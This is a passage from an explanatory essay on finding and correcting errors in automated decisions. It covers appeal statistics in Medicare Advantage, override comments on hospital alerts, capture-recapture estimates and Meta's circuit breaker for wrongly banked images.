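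The overturn rate is so much higher than the error rate because the wrongly refused are ten times as likely to appeal. If *e* is the error rate among refusals, *a* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *b* the share of rightly refused people who do, the proportion of appeals that come from wrongly refused people is

*e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)*

This comes to 53% here. The overturn rate also depends on how accurately the reviewers decide. Changing who appeals can therefore move it a long way while the quality of the original decisions stays the same:

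| Share of wrongly and rightly refused who appeal | Appeals | Overturn rate | Wrongful refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 0.1% | 58 | 65% | 36 |
| 10% and 1% | 380 | 52% | 180 |
| 20% and 1% | 580 | 65% | 360 |
| 30% and 10% | 2,400 | 30% | 540 |

An agency that makes appeals so difficult that hardly anyone tries has the same overturn rate as one whose clear letters have doubled the number of wrongly refused people who appeal. The agency with the lowest overturn rate corrects the most errors. To interpret its overturn rate, an agency needs the number of appeals and an estimate of how many unappealed refusals were wrong, which it can get by investigating a random sample of those refusals.

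None of these appeals involves the 1,000 wrongful grants, because the people who receive them have no reason to appeal and usually no one else is harmed directly enough to complain. Wrongful grants are found mainly when the agency looks for them or when a change of circumstances leads someone to reopen the file. By then, the claimant may owe a large debt. An agency that learned only from its appeals would see evidence that it was too strict but almost none that it was too generous.

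### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Health insurance in the United States provides large-scale figures. Medicare is the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and more than half of its members now get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. These insurers require *prior authorization* for many services, meaning they must agree to pay before the patient receives care. The figures include denials that people made without automation, so they cannot measure the error rate of software.

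*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of federal data by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials, roughly 9% of the total. If every unappealed denial was right, at most about 9% of all denials were wrong. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones seem to have been, the figure would be about 81%. The true share is probably between these two figures, but it can't be determined from the appeals data.

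A successful appeal does not prove the first decision was careless, because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the care. That would still be a context error, since the insurer lacked a relevant fact, but the fix would be to ask for the documents sooner.

KFF's newest analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), uses 2025 figures that the largest insurers had to publish on their websites. These insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the standard denials that patients or doctors appealed. These rates do not show that insurers became stricter or that appeals became harder to win, because they leave out smaller insurers and KFF weighted the averages by number of members, whereas the 2024 rates count every request equally. UnitedHealth, which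 denied 17% of standard requests, has about two-fifths of the members in the new average. It would have counted for less in an average by request, because in 2024 it handled fewer requests per member than most insurers.

The published figures also leave out the number of appeals. An insurer that reports approving 0% after appeal does not have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

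Results vary widely by type of care. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), the federal health department's watchdog, examined the decisions of 19 insurers in June 2024. It published its findings on nursing care in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares these with the watchdog's figures for two kinds of hospital. The last column of this table multiplies the share of denials appealed by the share of appeals won:

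| Care after a hospital stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The share of appeals won is more than twice as high for nursing facilities as for either kind of hospital, but the share of all denials reversed differs by only about four percentage points. The OIG concludes from the 95% that insurers denied some patients care they needed, and it worries about the denials that nobody appealed. That seems right for nursing facilities. But the 36% does not show that denials for long-term care hospitals are mostly sound, because more patients contested those, and it is unclear from the figures how many of the remaining denials were wrong.

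Half of the nursing-facility requests went through naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth. It denied 14% of them, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials that were appealed. Ross and Herman, reporting for the health news outlet STAT, describe a patient named Walter whose insurer stopped paying after naviHealth's algorithm predicted that she could leave a nursing home after a short stay. The company repeatedly cited the prediction in its assessments of her coverage. Her case shows how an algorithm can shape a denial that a person signs, but the 97% covers all of naviHealth's appealed denials, whether or not the algorithm influenced them.

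Insurers may also reverse a denial without having found a mistake. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The OIG has suggested that this encourages insurers to look closely at the first appeal. KFF mentions the possibility that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to give in to those it gets, because losing before the independent reviewer hurts its public quality rating. Insurers in two other programmes, which have no automatic outside review, overturned 47% and 43% of appealed denials. This fits either explanation, although the programmes also cover different patients and different care.

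An automatic second review of rejected appeals would add little work for the invented agency, whose reviewers reject 182 appeals a year. They wrongly reject 20 of those, and the second review could correct at most that many, so most of its value would have to come from making the first reviewers more careful.

Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers whose denials are overturned too often on appeal. An insurer could respond by making better initial decisions or by rejecting more appeals. If the agency's reviewers upheld 80 instead of 20 of the 200 wrongful refusals that reached them, its overturn rate would fall from 52% to 36%, and an official looking only at that rate would think the agency had improved.

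### Who appeals

People do not appeal simply in proportion to how strong their cases are. Among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, the share of denials that patients or doctors appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of those appeals. Many winnable equipment cases may have gone uncontested, though it's possible that only the people with the best evidence appealed.

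Changes over time also suggest that people leave winnable cases unappealed. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials each year. If the denials people hadn't been appealing were all unwinnable, the extra appeals should have lowered that rate. Insurers and their rules also changed over those years, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

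Help from someone with expertise or money probably matters a lot. A doctor can appeal on a Medicare patient's behalf. The drivers in a companion case against Uber belonged to the ADCU, a union supported by Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for workers' access to their data. A driver without that support would have struggled to pursue a multinational company through two levels of Dutch courts.

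The agency's average appeal rate could mask a difference between applicants who have help and those who don't. Suppose half of the 2,000 wrongly refused applicants have an adviser or a capable relative and 18% of them appeal, while only 2% of the other half do. There are still 200 appeals from wrongly refused people, but 162 of the 180 corrections go to the first half and 18 to the second. The agency would also learn of nine times as many mistakes in the first half as in the second.

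### Reaching people who do not appeal

The agency could help people appeal by having staff write down the facts over the phone, or by paying an independent advice charity to contact people it has refused. If this raised the second group's appeal rate from 2% to 18%, and they won as often as the first group, the agency would correct another 144 wrongful refusals a year. It should count corrections separately for people with and without help, since a general campaign might mostly reach those who would have appealed anyway.

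A group can also bring a claim for people who have not come forward. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has sued Uber on behalf of everyone who has driven for it in seven European countries since December 2020. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, alleges that Uber's software unlawfully decides which trips to offer drivers and what to pay them. Preliminary estimates by the foundation's economists suggest that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are one side's allegations. A collective claim suits this kind of decision because the loss on any one trip is too small for a driver to contest, and drivers may never learn about the trips they were not offered.

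The agency can also reopen cases without waiting for an application, as HMRC did when it ran the payroll check on open enquiries. The agency's 180 justified reversals corrected about one in 11 of its wrongful refusals. If 30 of those reversals involved arrears from a former employer, and people in that position appeal and win at the average rates, the agency has wrongly refused about 330 of them, and about 300 still haven't received their money. It could search its past refusals for single payments from an employer and phone those applicants. Where the missing fact is not in any file, it can only write to everyone who might be affected and ask.

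Language models could raise the number of appeals without any campaign, because an applicant could give one the refusal letter and a few facts and receive a competent appeal within minutes. If 30% of the wrongly refused and 10% of the rightly refused appealed, as in the last row of the earlier table, the agency would correct 540 wrongful refusals instead of 180, but it would have to decide 2,400 appeals instead of 380.

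Suppose each appeal costs £60 to decide and each wrong decision does £1,000 of harm. The additional appeals would cost about £121,000. They would correct 360 more wrongful refusals but create 162 more wrongful grants, preventing a net £198,000 of harm, so they would be worth the expense. But if the workload made reviewers hurry and they recognised only 60% of the wrongful refusals they reviewed, the additional appeals would prevent £18,000 of harm for the same cost.

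Reviewers could save time by looking first for a new fact and the evidence for it. If a well-written letter cites Ben's employer but attaches nothing, the reviewer has a reason to phone the employer, but she can check very little in three pages of argument with no new fact. The appeal form can ask for the fact in one sentence, which also helps applicants who write badly or have no software to write for them.

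## Finding context errors across many decisions

When Ben wins his appeal, the agency learns that its software misread his income, but not how many other applicants have lost money the same way or which other facts the software gets wrong. To find out, the agency has to examine many decisions together, and each available source of evidence covers only some of the errors.

### Where different errors show up

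| Source | Context errors it reveals | Context errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override logs | Facts that reviewers keep finding in the cases they see | Unreviewed cases, and errors that reviewers accept |
| Reviewers' comments | The missing fact itself, even if the rule was always wrong | Errors that nobody describes |
| Appeals | Facts that only the applicant knows | Wrongful grants and uncontested refusals |
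| Complaints | Mistakes that people notice in letters and records | Mistakes that people have no way of noticing |
| Random audits | Any common error, including wrongful grants | Rare errors, and facts the auditor cannot find |
| Later outcomes | Predictions that proved wrong | Recent decisions, and those that prevent anyone from seeing the outcome |
| Changes in inputs | New codes, broken data feeds, new kinds of applicant | Rules that were wrong from the start |

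Complaints may miss as many errors as appeals do. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* compares complaints with the records of 5,375 patients at 14 hospitals. Reviewers found 498 adverse events in the records, meaning cases in which care had harmed someone. Those patients had made only 69 complaints and legal claims. Even if each was about a different adverse event, patients would have reported less than 14% of the total.

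Complaints can reveal errors that an override log records as agreement. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert that proposed drugs and tests for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors later cancelled eight of the prescriptions they had signed through the alert, giving "error" as the reason. In four of those cases, the patient had pointed out the mistake. One patient had found an unfamiliar drug in a visit summary.

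When an agency checks its decisions against later outcomes, it has to pay attention to dates. If it refuses someone in March because it expects his wages to continue, and payroll records show no wages in April, the prediction was wrong. But if it refuses him because it believes he lives abroad, and he is living in the country in June, he may have moved back after the decision. The agency has to establish where he was living on the day it decided.

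Changes in inputs can reveal an error before it has harmed many people. The agency could track how often each income code appears, how many fields are empty and how large payments are, and investigate when any of these shifts. It should also compare the date of each event with the date someone recorded it, because checking the values alone would not reveal a delay. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports that hospital staff often enter abnormal vital signs after the fact, which makes it hard to design an alert that responds to a patient's current condition.

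Counting outputs matters too, because some faults stop a system from producing them. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at a Boston hospital that reminded doctors to monitor thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. The alert stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. Doctors cannot override or comment on an alert that never appears, and Wright and colleagues found this kind of failure particularly hard to detect, but it does reduce the number of alerts. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison of six statistical methods for spotting unusual changes, all of which found known malfunctions in four hospital systems. Such methods may also raise many false alarms, which staff have to investigate.

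### Reading an override log

A rise in overrides may have nothing to do with the quality of the software's decisions. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception, bad timing or a sound clinical decision. Workload also matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on nurses' self-reports, so it cannot prove that the extra alerts caused the overrides.

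An override log is more useful when broken down by the facts of each case. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts warning that a patient's genes affect how the body processes certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts overall, but only 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, which treats arthritis and similar conditions.

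In the same data, doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had previously had a painkiller of this type, and only about 4% of the rest. Perhaps doctors saw little reason to stop a drug that a patient had already taken without trouble. Rheumatologists probably see many such patients, so their overrides may not have been careless. The log isn't enough to confirm this explanation, but reviewers can use it to choose which charts to read.

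The invented agency could break down its overrides by income source, office and length of employment. If reviewers override one in ten refusals overall but half of those based on a single large payment, the agency has probably found a fact that the software handles badly. It still has to check whether the reviewers were right. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) treats nurses' overrides of a triage system as a noisy signal of quality. The system's developers are setting up checks of the overrides' clinical accuracy to see whether they can also serve as correct answers.

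### Irritated comments in Boston

A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, noticed that some of the comments on overridden alerts sounded angry. One user had written "He is on beta blocker!" about an alert recommending a beta blocker. The patient was taking carvedilol, which is a beta blocker, but the drug dictionary put it in a class that the rule did not include. Another alert called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, even if they were only using it as eye drops.

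Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, investigated whether the comments staff write when overriding alerts could systematically reveal faulty rules. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert that staff saw. Of these, 120 had at least ten override comments each, for a total of 36,369. For each of the 120 rules, a reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and compared them with the rule's logic and the patients' charts. A second reviewer assessed the findings for each rule, and the two discussed any disagreements.

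The reviewers classified a rule as broken if at least one alert contradicted the rule's stated logic. They classified a rule as improvable if its logic worked as written but left out an important fact in a patient's chart. They found 62 broken rules, 13 improvable ones and 45 with neither fault.

The 75 faulty rules were 27% of all the rules in use. Aaron and colleagues call this a minimum, because they did not examine the 162 rules with fewer comments. But one wrong alert was enough for a rule to count as broken, so some of the 62 broken rules may have worked well for most patients. The 27% therefore does not show how many alerts were wrong.

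Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways of deciding which rules to investigate first. The first ranked rules by the share of their alerts that attracted a comment. The second ranked them by the share of their comments that contained any of a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested annoyance. The third used a *naive Bayes classifier*, a simple program that learns from labelled examples which words are typical of each category. A team member had labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and the program used these to classify the rest.

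The rankings were compared by the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that a ranking puts a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5 | 12 or 13 on average |
| Frequency of comments | 0.487 | 8 |
| Irritated words | 0.723 | 16 |
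| Trained classifier | 0.738 | 17 |

Ranking rules by how often staff commented on them was slightly worse at finding faulty rules than ordering them at random. The overall difference is too small to mean much, but the top 20 rules included clearly fewer faulty ones than expected by chance. Staff may comment often on a good alert because they use the comment box for clinical notes, such as that the patient is going home today.

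The word list did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work. It might do worse elsewhere, because the team had refined it on the same hospitals' comments. Partners did not need to choose between them, because comments averaged only 25 characters and its staff read all of them every day in an email that highlighted the irritated ones. The invented agency needs a ranking even less, since 500 overrides a year come to about two forms per working day.

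Comments can also reveal a rule that has been wrong from the start. Alert counts can miss such a rule because the number of alerts may never change.

### Comments that arrive within minutes

A comment box attached to an override collects a lot of text, much of it irrelevant. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) compared this kind of box with a dedicated feedback link at two hospital groups, Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Each alert displayed a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face, and clicking one opened a window for comments.

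Between January 2019 and June 2022, staff left 623,270 override comments, about one for every 76 alerts. They left only 2,639 through the faces, or one for every 18,000 alerts. But more of the face comments pointed to something that needed changing, and they reached the responsible team at once, whereas the override comments arrived in a daily email. A frown without a comment was no use because the team could not tell whether the person disliked the alert or the whole computer system.

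The speed mattered when one hospital group accidentally released a test version of an alert meant to warn anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a type of antidepressant. A staff member had made the alert appear for every adult to make it easier to take a screenshot. Complaints came through the faces within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the fault within four hours, by which time the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. The ordinary IT help desk passed on the same problem later.

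Another comment revealed a context error at a small community hospital. An alert asked doctors to restore a patient's "primary team" whenever someone had removed it, but patients at this hospital had no primary team, so the alert appeared for all of them. The totals would probably have hidden the error, because even if every doctor there overrode the alert every time, the override rate for a large hospital group would barely change. The comment prompted the team reviewing the comments to follow up and learn how the hospital worked.

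Rubins and colleagues also classified 200 randomly chosen comments, 100 from each channel. They attributed 12% to alerts that were wrong because the relevant fact was not in a form the software could read, such as "Verbal with patient". Another 14% came from people who should not have received the alert. These figures are only a rough guide, because the sample drew equally from both channels even though one had more than 200 times as many comments as the other.

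The Boston team spent about an hour each working day reading comments and up to another half hour checking patients' charts. Some comments were meant for someone else. For example, some staff responded to a warning about MRI scans by writing that the patient's metal implant was safe, but the people doing the scan never saw these notes. A few staff typed in their passwords. The agency should therefore state on its comment box who will read the comments and how soon.

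The team that reads free-text entries should also reply to the staff who write them. Rubins and colleagues tried to tell each person what the team had found, and report that staff were often grateful to learn that someone read their comments. Most free-text entries were meaningless in the Riyadh hospitals studied by Alsaidan and colleagues, possibly because staff assumed they went unread.

### Language models as readers

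Vanderbilt's staff now leave about 86,000 override comments a year, and language models can reduce the work of reading them. For *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), Liu, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, 3,919 comments on eight alerts and asked it to group the reasons for overriding each alert. Two doctors summarised the same comments by hand, and five experts rated all the summaries without knowing which came from the model.

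The experts rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than the doctors' (3.4 versus 2.7 out of 5). Clarity, accuracy and usefulness ratings were about the same, and the experts found no invented reasons. One alert recommended treatment to prevent blood clots, and several doctors had overridden it because the patient was "ambulatory", meaning able to walk. GPT-4 identified this reason, but one of the human summaries left it out, and the other took "ambulatory" to mean that the patient was in an outpatient clinic.

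Processing a year's comments on 195 alerts would have cost about eight dollars at late-2023 prices, so expense is no obstacle, but the quality of the summaries might be. The experts' completeness score of 3.4 means they were close to neutral on whether GPT-4 had missed anything important. Some of its categories, such as "specific medical circumstances", were also too vague to act on, whereas a human summarizer pointed out that one alert checked the timing of a blood test incorrectly.

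Newer models would probably write better summaries, but a list of common reasons can still leave out the rare comment that matters most, such as the one from the small hospital with no primary teams. The agency could ask a model to list comments that mention an unexpected fact separately, with their case numbers, and have a person read those comments in full.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts, or whether they would identify faulty rules more reliably than a list of words that express irritation. In an earlier study, *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), Liu, Wright and colleagues gave ChatGPT a summary of each alert's logic and asked it to suggest improvements. That method doesn't require comments, so the agency could also use it on rules that no one has complained about.

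### A spike at the Mayo Clinic

An organisation with hundreds of rules may have to start by counting how often staff override each one. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, between January and June 2023. Eleven of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

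Eight of the eleven alerts had a steady number of overrides. More than 30 experts discussed these eight in a single session and blamed the overrides on regulatory requirements for four alerts, poor design for three and overlapping tasks for one. One of the badly designed alerts told nurses to arrange a suicide assessment for patients who had a diagnosis such as depression on their general problem list, even if they were in hospital for something else. Nurses took no action on 98% of these alerts. The fault was present throughout the six months, so anyone looking only for sudden changes would have missed it.

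Overrides of the other three alerts rose sharply. One warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides of this alert jumped in April 2023 and came to make up almost 10% of all overrides. Most of the increase came from one site.

The experts did not know this alert well enough to explain the rise, so the researchers set up two smaller groups. Technical staff examined the alert's triggers and settings and found no logical error and no change during the period. Clinicians and managers from the site then discussed why people were overriding it.

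Around the time of the spike, Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 and required staff to wear them only around high-risk patients, such as those with weak immune systems. The alert was originally a surveillance tool for infection-control administrators, but Mayo later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors at work. Nurses at the site felt checking isolation rules was not their job. Many were new because of high staff turnover, and the site had more complicated patients and infection rules than the rest of Mayo.

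The end of universal masking fits the timing, but it applied across Mayo and cannot by itself explain an increase that came mainly from one site. The local conditions help explain the difference, although interviews cannot show how much each contributed. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection-control administrators and no longer interrupting anyone with it. They did not report whether this reduced overrides.

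Mayo's dashboard had shown the increase but not its cause, which was a change in hospital policy. Because the software hadn't changed, the researchers might have concluded that nothing was wrong if they had stopped after the technical check. An agency that sees a similar increase should list recent changes in policy, staffing and paperwork, and ask the reviewers who made the overrides what they were seeing.

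The agency should first check that the spike is not due to chance. Al Wahsh and colleagues looked for points where the number of alerts at least doubled or halved. That works with thousands of alerts a week, but the agency has only about ten overrides a week. If one type of override normally occurs twice a week, it will occur four or more times in about one week in seven by chance. Over four weeks, a doubling from eight to 16 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the agency should count rare types over four weeks.

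### How many cases to audit

Random audits do not depend on anyone noticing a problem, so they are the best way to look for wrongful grants. A random sample of 400 of the agency's 80,000 grants should contain about five of the 1,000 wrong ones and has less than a 1% chance of containing none.

Five errors show that there is a problem but are too few to measure it well. Allowing for chance, the agency could conclude only that it makes between 330 and 2,300 wrongful grants a year. A sample of the same number of refusals should include about 40 wrong ones, which would put the annual total of wrongful refusals between roughly 1,400 and 2,600. Rarer errors need larger samples for the same relative precision.

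Small groups of errors are even harder to find. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 wrongful grants have the same cause, such as a form that leaves out seasonal work. If each grant has a one in 200 chance of being in the sample, the audit has only about a 22% chance of including any of the 50 (1 − 0.995^50).

The agency can work out how many cases it needs. If a share *p* of decisions has a particular error, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains none is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that has to be 5%, which gives

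*n ≈ 3 / p*

At £30 a case, the costs differ enormously:

| Error to find | Share of decisions | Cases needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrongful refusal | 10% of refusals | 30 | £900 |
| Any wrongful grant | 1.25% of grants | 240 | £7,200 |
| One of the group of 50 | 0.0625% of grants | 4,800 | £144,000 |

The same rule helps to interpret an audit that finds no errors. If none of the 400 audited grants involves an unreported seasonal job, the agency can be 95% confident that such errors affect less than 3/400, or 0.75%, of all grants, which could still mean up to 600 people.

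A clue from another source can greatly reduce the number of cases an audit needs to check. Suppose a reviewer mentions the seasonal-work problem in a comment, and all 50 errors are among 2,000 grants to people in farming and tourism. The error rate in that group is 2.5%, so the agency needs to check only 120 cases instead of 4,800. It should still audit some grants at random.

These sample sizes assume that the auditor recognises every error in the cases she checks. If she reads only the file, she will miss a seasonal job that the file does not mention, however many cases she checks. If phone calls and payroll records let her recognise 70% of the errors, she needs to check about 170 cases instead of 120. One error may also look like an isolated mistake. She has to record its cause and search for other cases with the same features before the agency can know that the error affects a group of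 cases.

Research on drug side effects suggests that looking for errors finds many more of them than waiting for reports. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* estimates that a review of one group of patients identified 75% of the kidney injuries caused by drugs, while France's database of voluntary reports captured 6.1%. The researchers estimated the total number of injuries from the overlap between the two sources.

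### Estimating unseen errors from an overlap

The agency could use the same method to estimate how many errors none of its channels has found. Suppose calls to its helpline revealed that 120 of last year's refusals relied on out-of-date income figures, and a later comparison with payroll records revealed 80 such refusals. Sixteen were in both groups.

The payroll comparison therefore found 16 of the 120 errors that callers had reported, or about 13%. If it also found 13% of all such errors, its 80 must be 13% of the total, which makes the total 600. The general formula is

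*total ≈ A × B / both*

where *A* and *B* are the numbers that each channel found. Here, 120 × 80 / 16 = 600. The two channels together found 184 different errors, so about 416 remain unseen. With only 16 cases in common, the estimate is rough, and the true total could easily be anywhere from about 360 to 800.

*Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* used this method to estimate how many salmonella infections laboratories had detected. It matched 11,017 cases from one reporting network with 4,548 from another and found 3,869 in both. This suggested a total of about 12,950, including 1,254 that both networks had missed.

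The researchers matched cases by date of birth, gender and postal code, and left out cases missing any of these details. When they added the incomplete cases without finding any new matches, the estimate rose to about 15,350. Missed matches make the overlap look too small and the total too large. If the agency's staff recognised only eight of the 16 shared cases, because callers had moved or changed their names, the agency's estimate would double to 1,200.

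*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that used the same method, lists matching as one of several conditions. Both sources must also define a case the same way and cover the same place, period and fixed population. Every case must be equally likely to be found, and the sources must be independent, meaning that being in one does not change a case's chance of being in the other.

Independence is the hardest condition for the agency to meet. Suppose it compared helpline calls with appeals instead of payroll records. People with an adviser are more likely to do both, so the overlap might be 48 instead of 16. The formula would then give a total of 200, even though there were still 600 errors. The agency would think it had only 48 left to find when there were 448. The estimate would largely miss people who neither call nor appeal, the people the agency most needs to reach.

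Dependence can also raise the estimate. If staff removed most of the helpline cases from the payroll comparison to avoid doing the work twice, the overlap might fall to four and the estimate would rise to 2,400. Overrides and appeals are an unsuitable pair for the same reason. When a reviewer overrides a refusal before it takes effect, the applicant has nothing to appeal, so the same error will rarely appear in both.

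A random audit avoids most of this dependence because chance determines which cases it includes. Suppose the agency investigates 500 of last year's refusals, including any it has since reversed, and finds that 50 were wrong. If appeals had already corrected five of those 50, then appeals correct about 10% of wrongful refusals. The audit does not have to be large enough to find every kind of error. However, the auditor must not look at the appeal file first, or she will recognise the appealed errors more easily than the others.

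## Escalating a pattern and stopping further harm

A reviewer at the agency reverses a refusal because an employer never reported that the applicant had left his job, and the software assumed he was still earning. A week later, a colleague reverses another refusal for the same reason. Neither reviewer can change the rule, so it will keep causing wrongful refusals until someone with the power to stop it hears about both cases. The agency has to decide in advance how many such cases count as a suspected pattern, who should hear about it, how soon that person must act, and who can stop the rule without asking permission. Facebook's owner, Meta, had an alarm for this kind of pattern in 2022, but it did not stop the error.

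### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It looked like the crest of the National Police but showed three officers beating someone on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). Meta removed it 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains why. The Board independently reviews Meta's decisions about what people post. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations.

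Meta keeps *Media Matching Service banks*, which are mostly collections of images and videos that its reviewers have judged to break a rule. Software turns each image into a string of data called a hash and acts on any post that matches. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta said two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank, so the second check evidently failed too. The software then removed every copy of the cartoon it found, including the one in this old comment, which had been viewed three times.

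Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of the appeals, or 98%. Each successful appeal reversed one removal but left the image in the bank. The Colombian user was apparently one of the five who lost. On appeal, Meta dropped its original reason but upheld the removal under a different rule, against inciting violence. The user then went to the Board, which a user who had won would have had little reason to do. If Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the cartoon might have stayed in the bank even longer.

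Meta was already looking for banked images that led to many successful appeals. The cartoon triggered an alert to its engineers around the time Meta removed the user's comment, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had notified the teams with the authority to decide that the cartoon broke no rule. After the Board took the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals and any resulting strikes and limits on users' accounts.

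Meta counted the affected posts but barred the Board from publishing the figure, which is still secret. Meta said the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the banks. The Board, which knew the figure, called the removals extremely disproportionate even for a company of Meta's size.

### What Meta changed

The Board made three recommendations and set a test for each:

| Recommendation | The Board's test | Meta's public position |
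|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked images that attract many appeals and many successful ones | Tell the Board which rates trigger a review, and confirm publicly that all banks of violating content have one | Complete |
| Limit the time between flagging an image and removing it from the bank | Give the Board a target and a year of data on progress towards it | Complete |
| Publish error rates for each content policy | Include them in Meta's regular enforcement report | Refused |

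Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" used by some of its teams. The breaker pauses action on a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successes to failures is "reasonable", so that reviewers can check the images again. This would have suited the cartoon, where almost every appeal succeeded. Meta expected more teams to adopt the feature but did not promise it for every image bank. For some established banks, teams also identified images with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

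Progress after that was slow. In May, Meta (2023) reported that some teams were still searching successful appeals by hand for wrongly banked images. For some types of violation, it now required three reviewers to agree before an image entered a bank. In November, Meta (2023) declared the first recommendation complete. Its update described a working group on common standards but did not give the appeal rates that trigger a review.

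By the end of 2024, Meta had a system that temporarily stopped action on a banked image when it matched a large number of harmless posts. Staff were expected to review the image within 36 hours. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta added that it permanently suspends enforcement against the image if staff miss that target. Meta had shared the full guidance with the Board confidentially and considered the second recommendation complete.

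The permanent suspension may be the most important change. In 2022, the software kept removing the cartoon while the alert went unreviewed, so the delay hurt users. Under the new rule, a delay leads to fewer removals. But a sudden rise in matches can come from a harmful video that is spreading quickly, and a late review would leave it online. An organisation might accept that risk for political cartoons but not for images of child abuse.

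Nobody outside Meta can tell how well this works. Meta has not said in its updates how often staff meet the target or how many wrongful removals the pauses prevent. The Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* says that Meta has been refining the system, but it gives no error rates either. Meta refused to publish them, arguing that figures for individual banks could mislead people because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a fair point about a bank that only sends images to reviewers, but the Board had asked for figures by policy, not by bank. In the cartoon case, the later steps corrected only the posts whose owners appealed and won.

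### How many successful appeals should raise an alarm

A circuit breaker needs a number. About 52% of the agency's appeals normally succeed. If the appeals under one rule were no different from the rest, the chance that at least 11 of 12 would succeed is

*12 × 0.52¹¹ × 0.48 + 0.52¹² ≈ 0.5%*

This probability is small enough to justify an investigation. But an organisation that ran the same check on 200 rules, each with 12 appeals, should expect about one false alarm even if none of the rules were faulty.

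The invented agency has the opposite problem. It receives only 380 appeals a year, so at most 31 of its rules could reach 12, and it would get a false alarm about once in seven years. The danger is that a real fault will go unnoticed for months. Suppose the rule about unreported leaving dates wrongly refuses 300 people a year, of whom 30 appeal and 27 win. The agency could choose between these triggers:

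| Successful appeals needed | Chance by luck | False alarms in 200 rules | Chance of catching this rule at the first count | People wrongly refused by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
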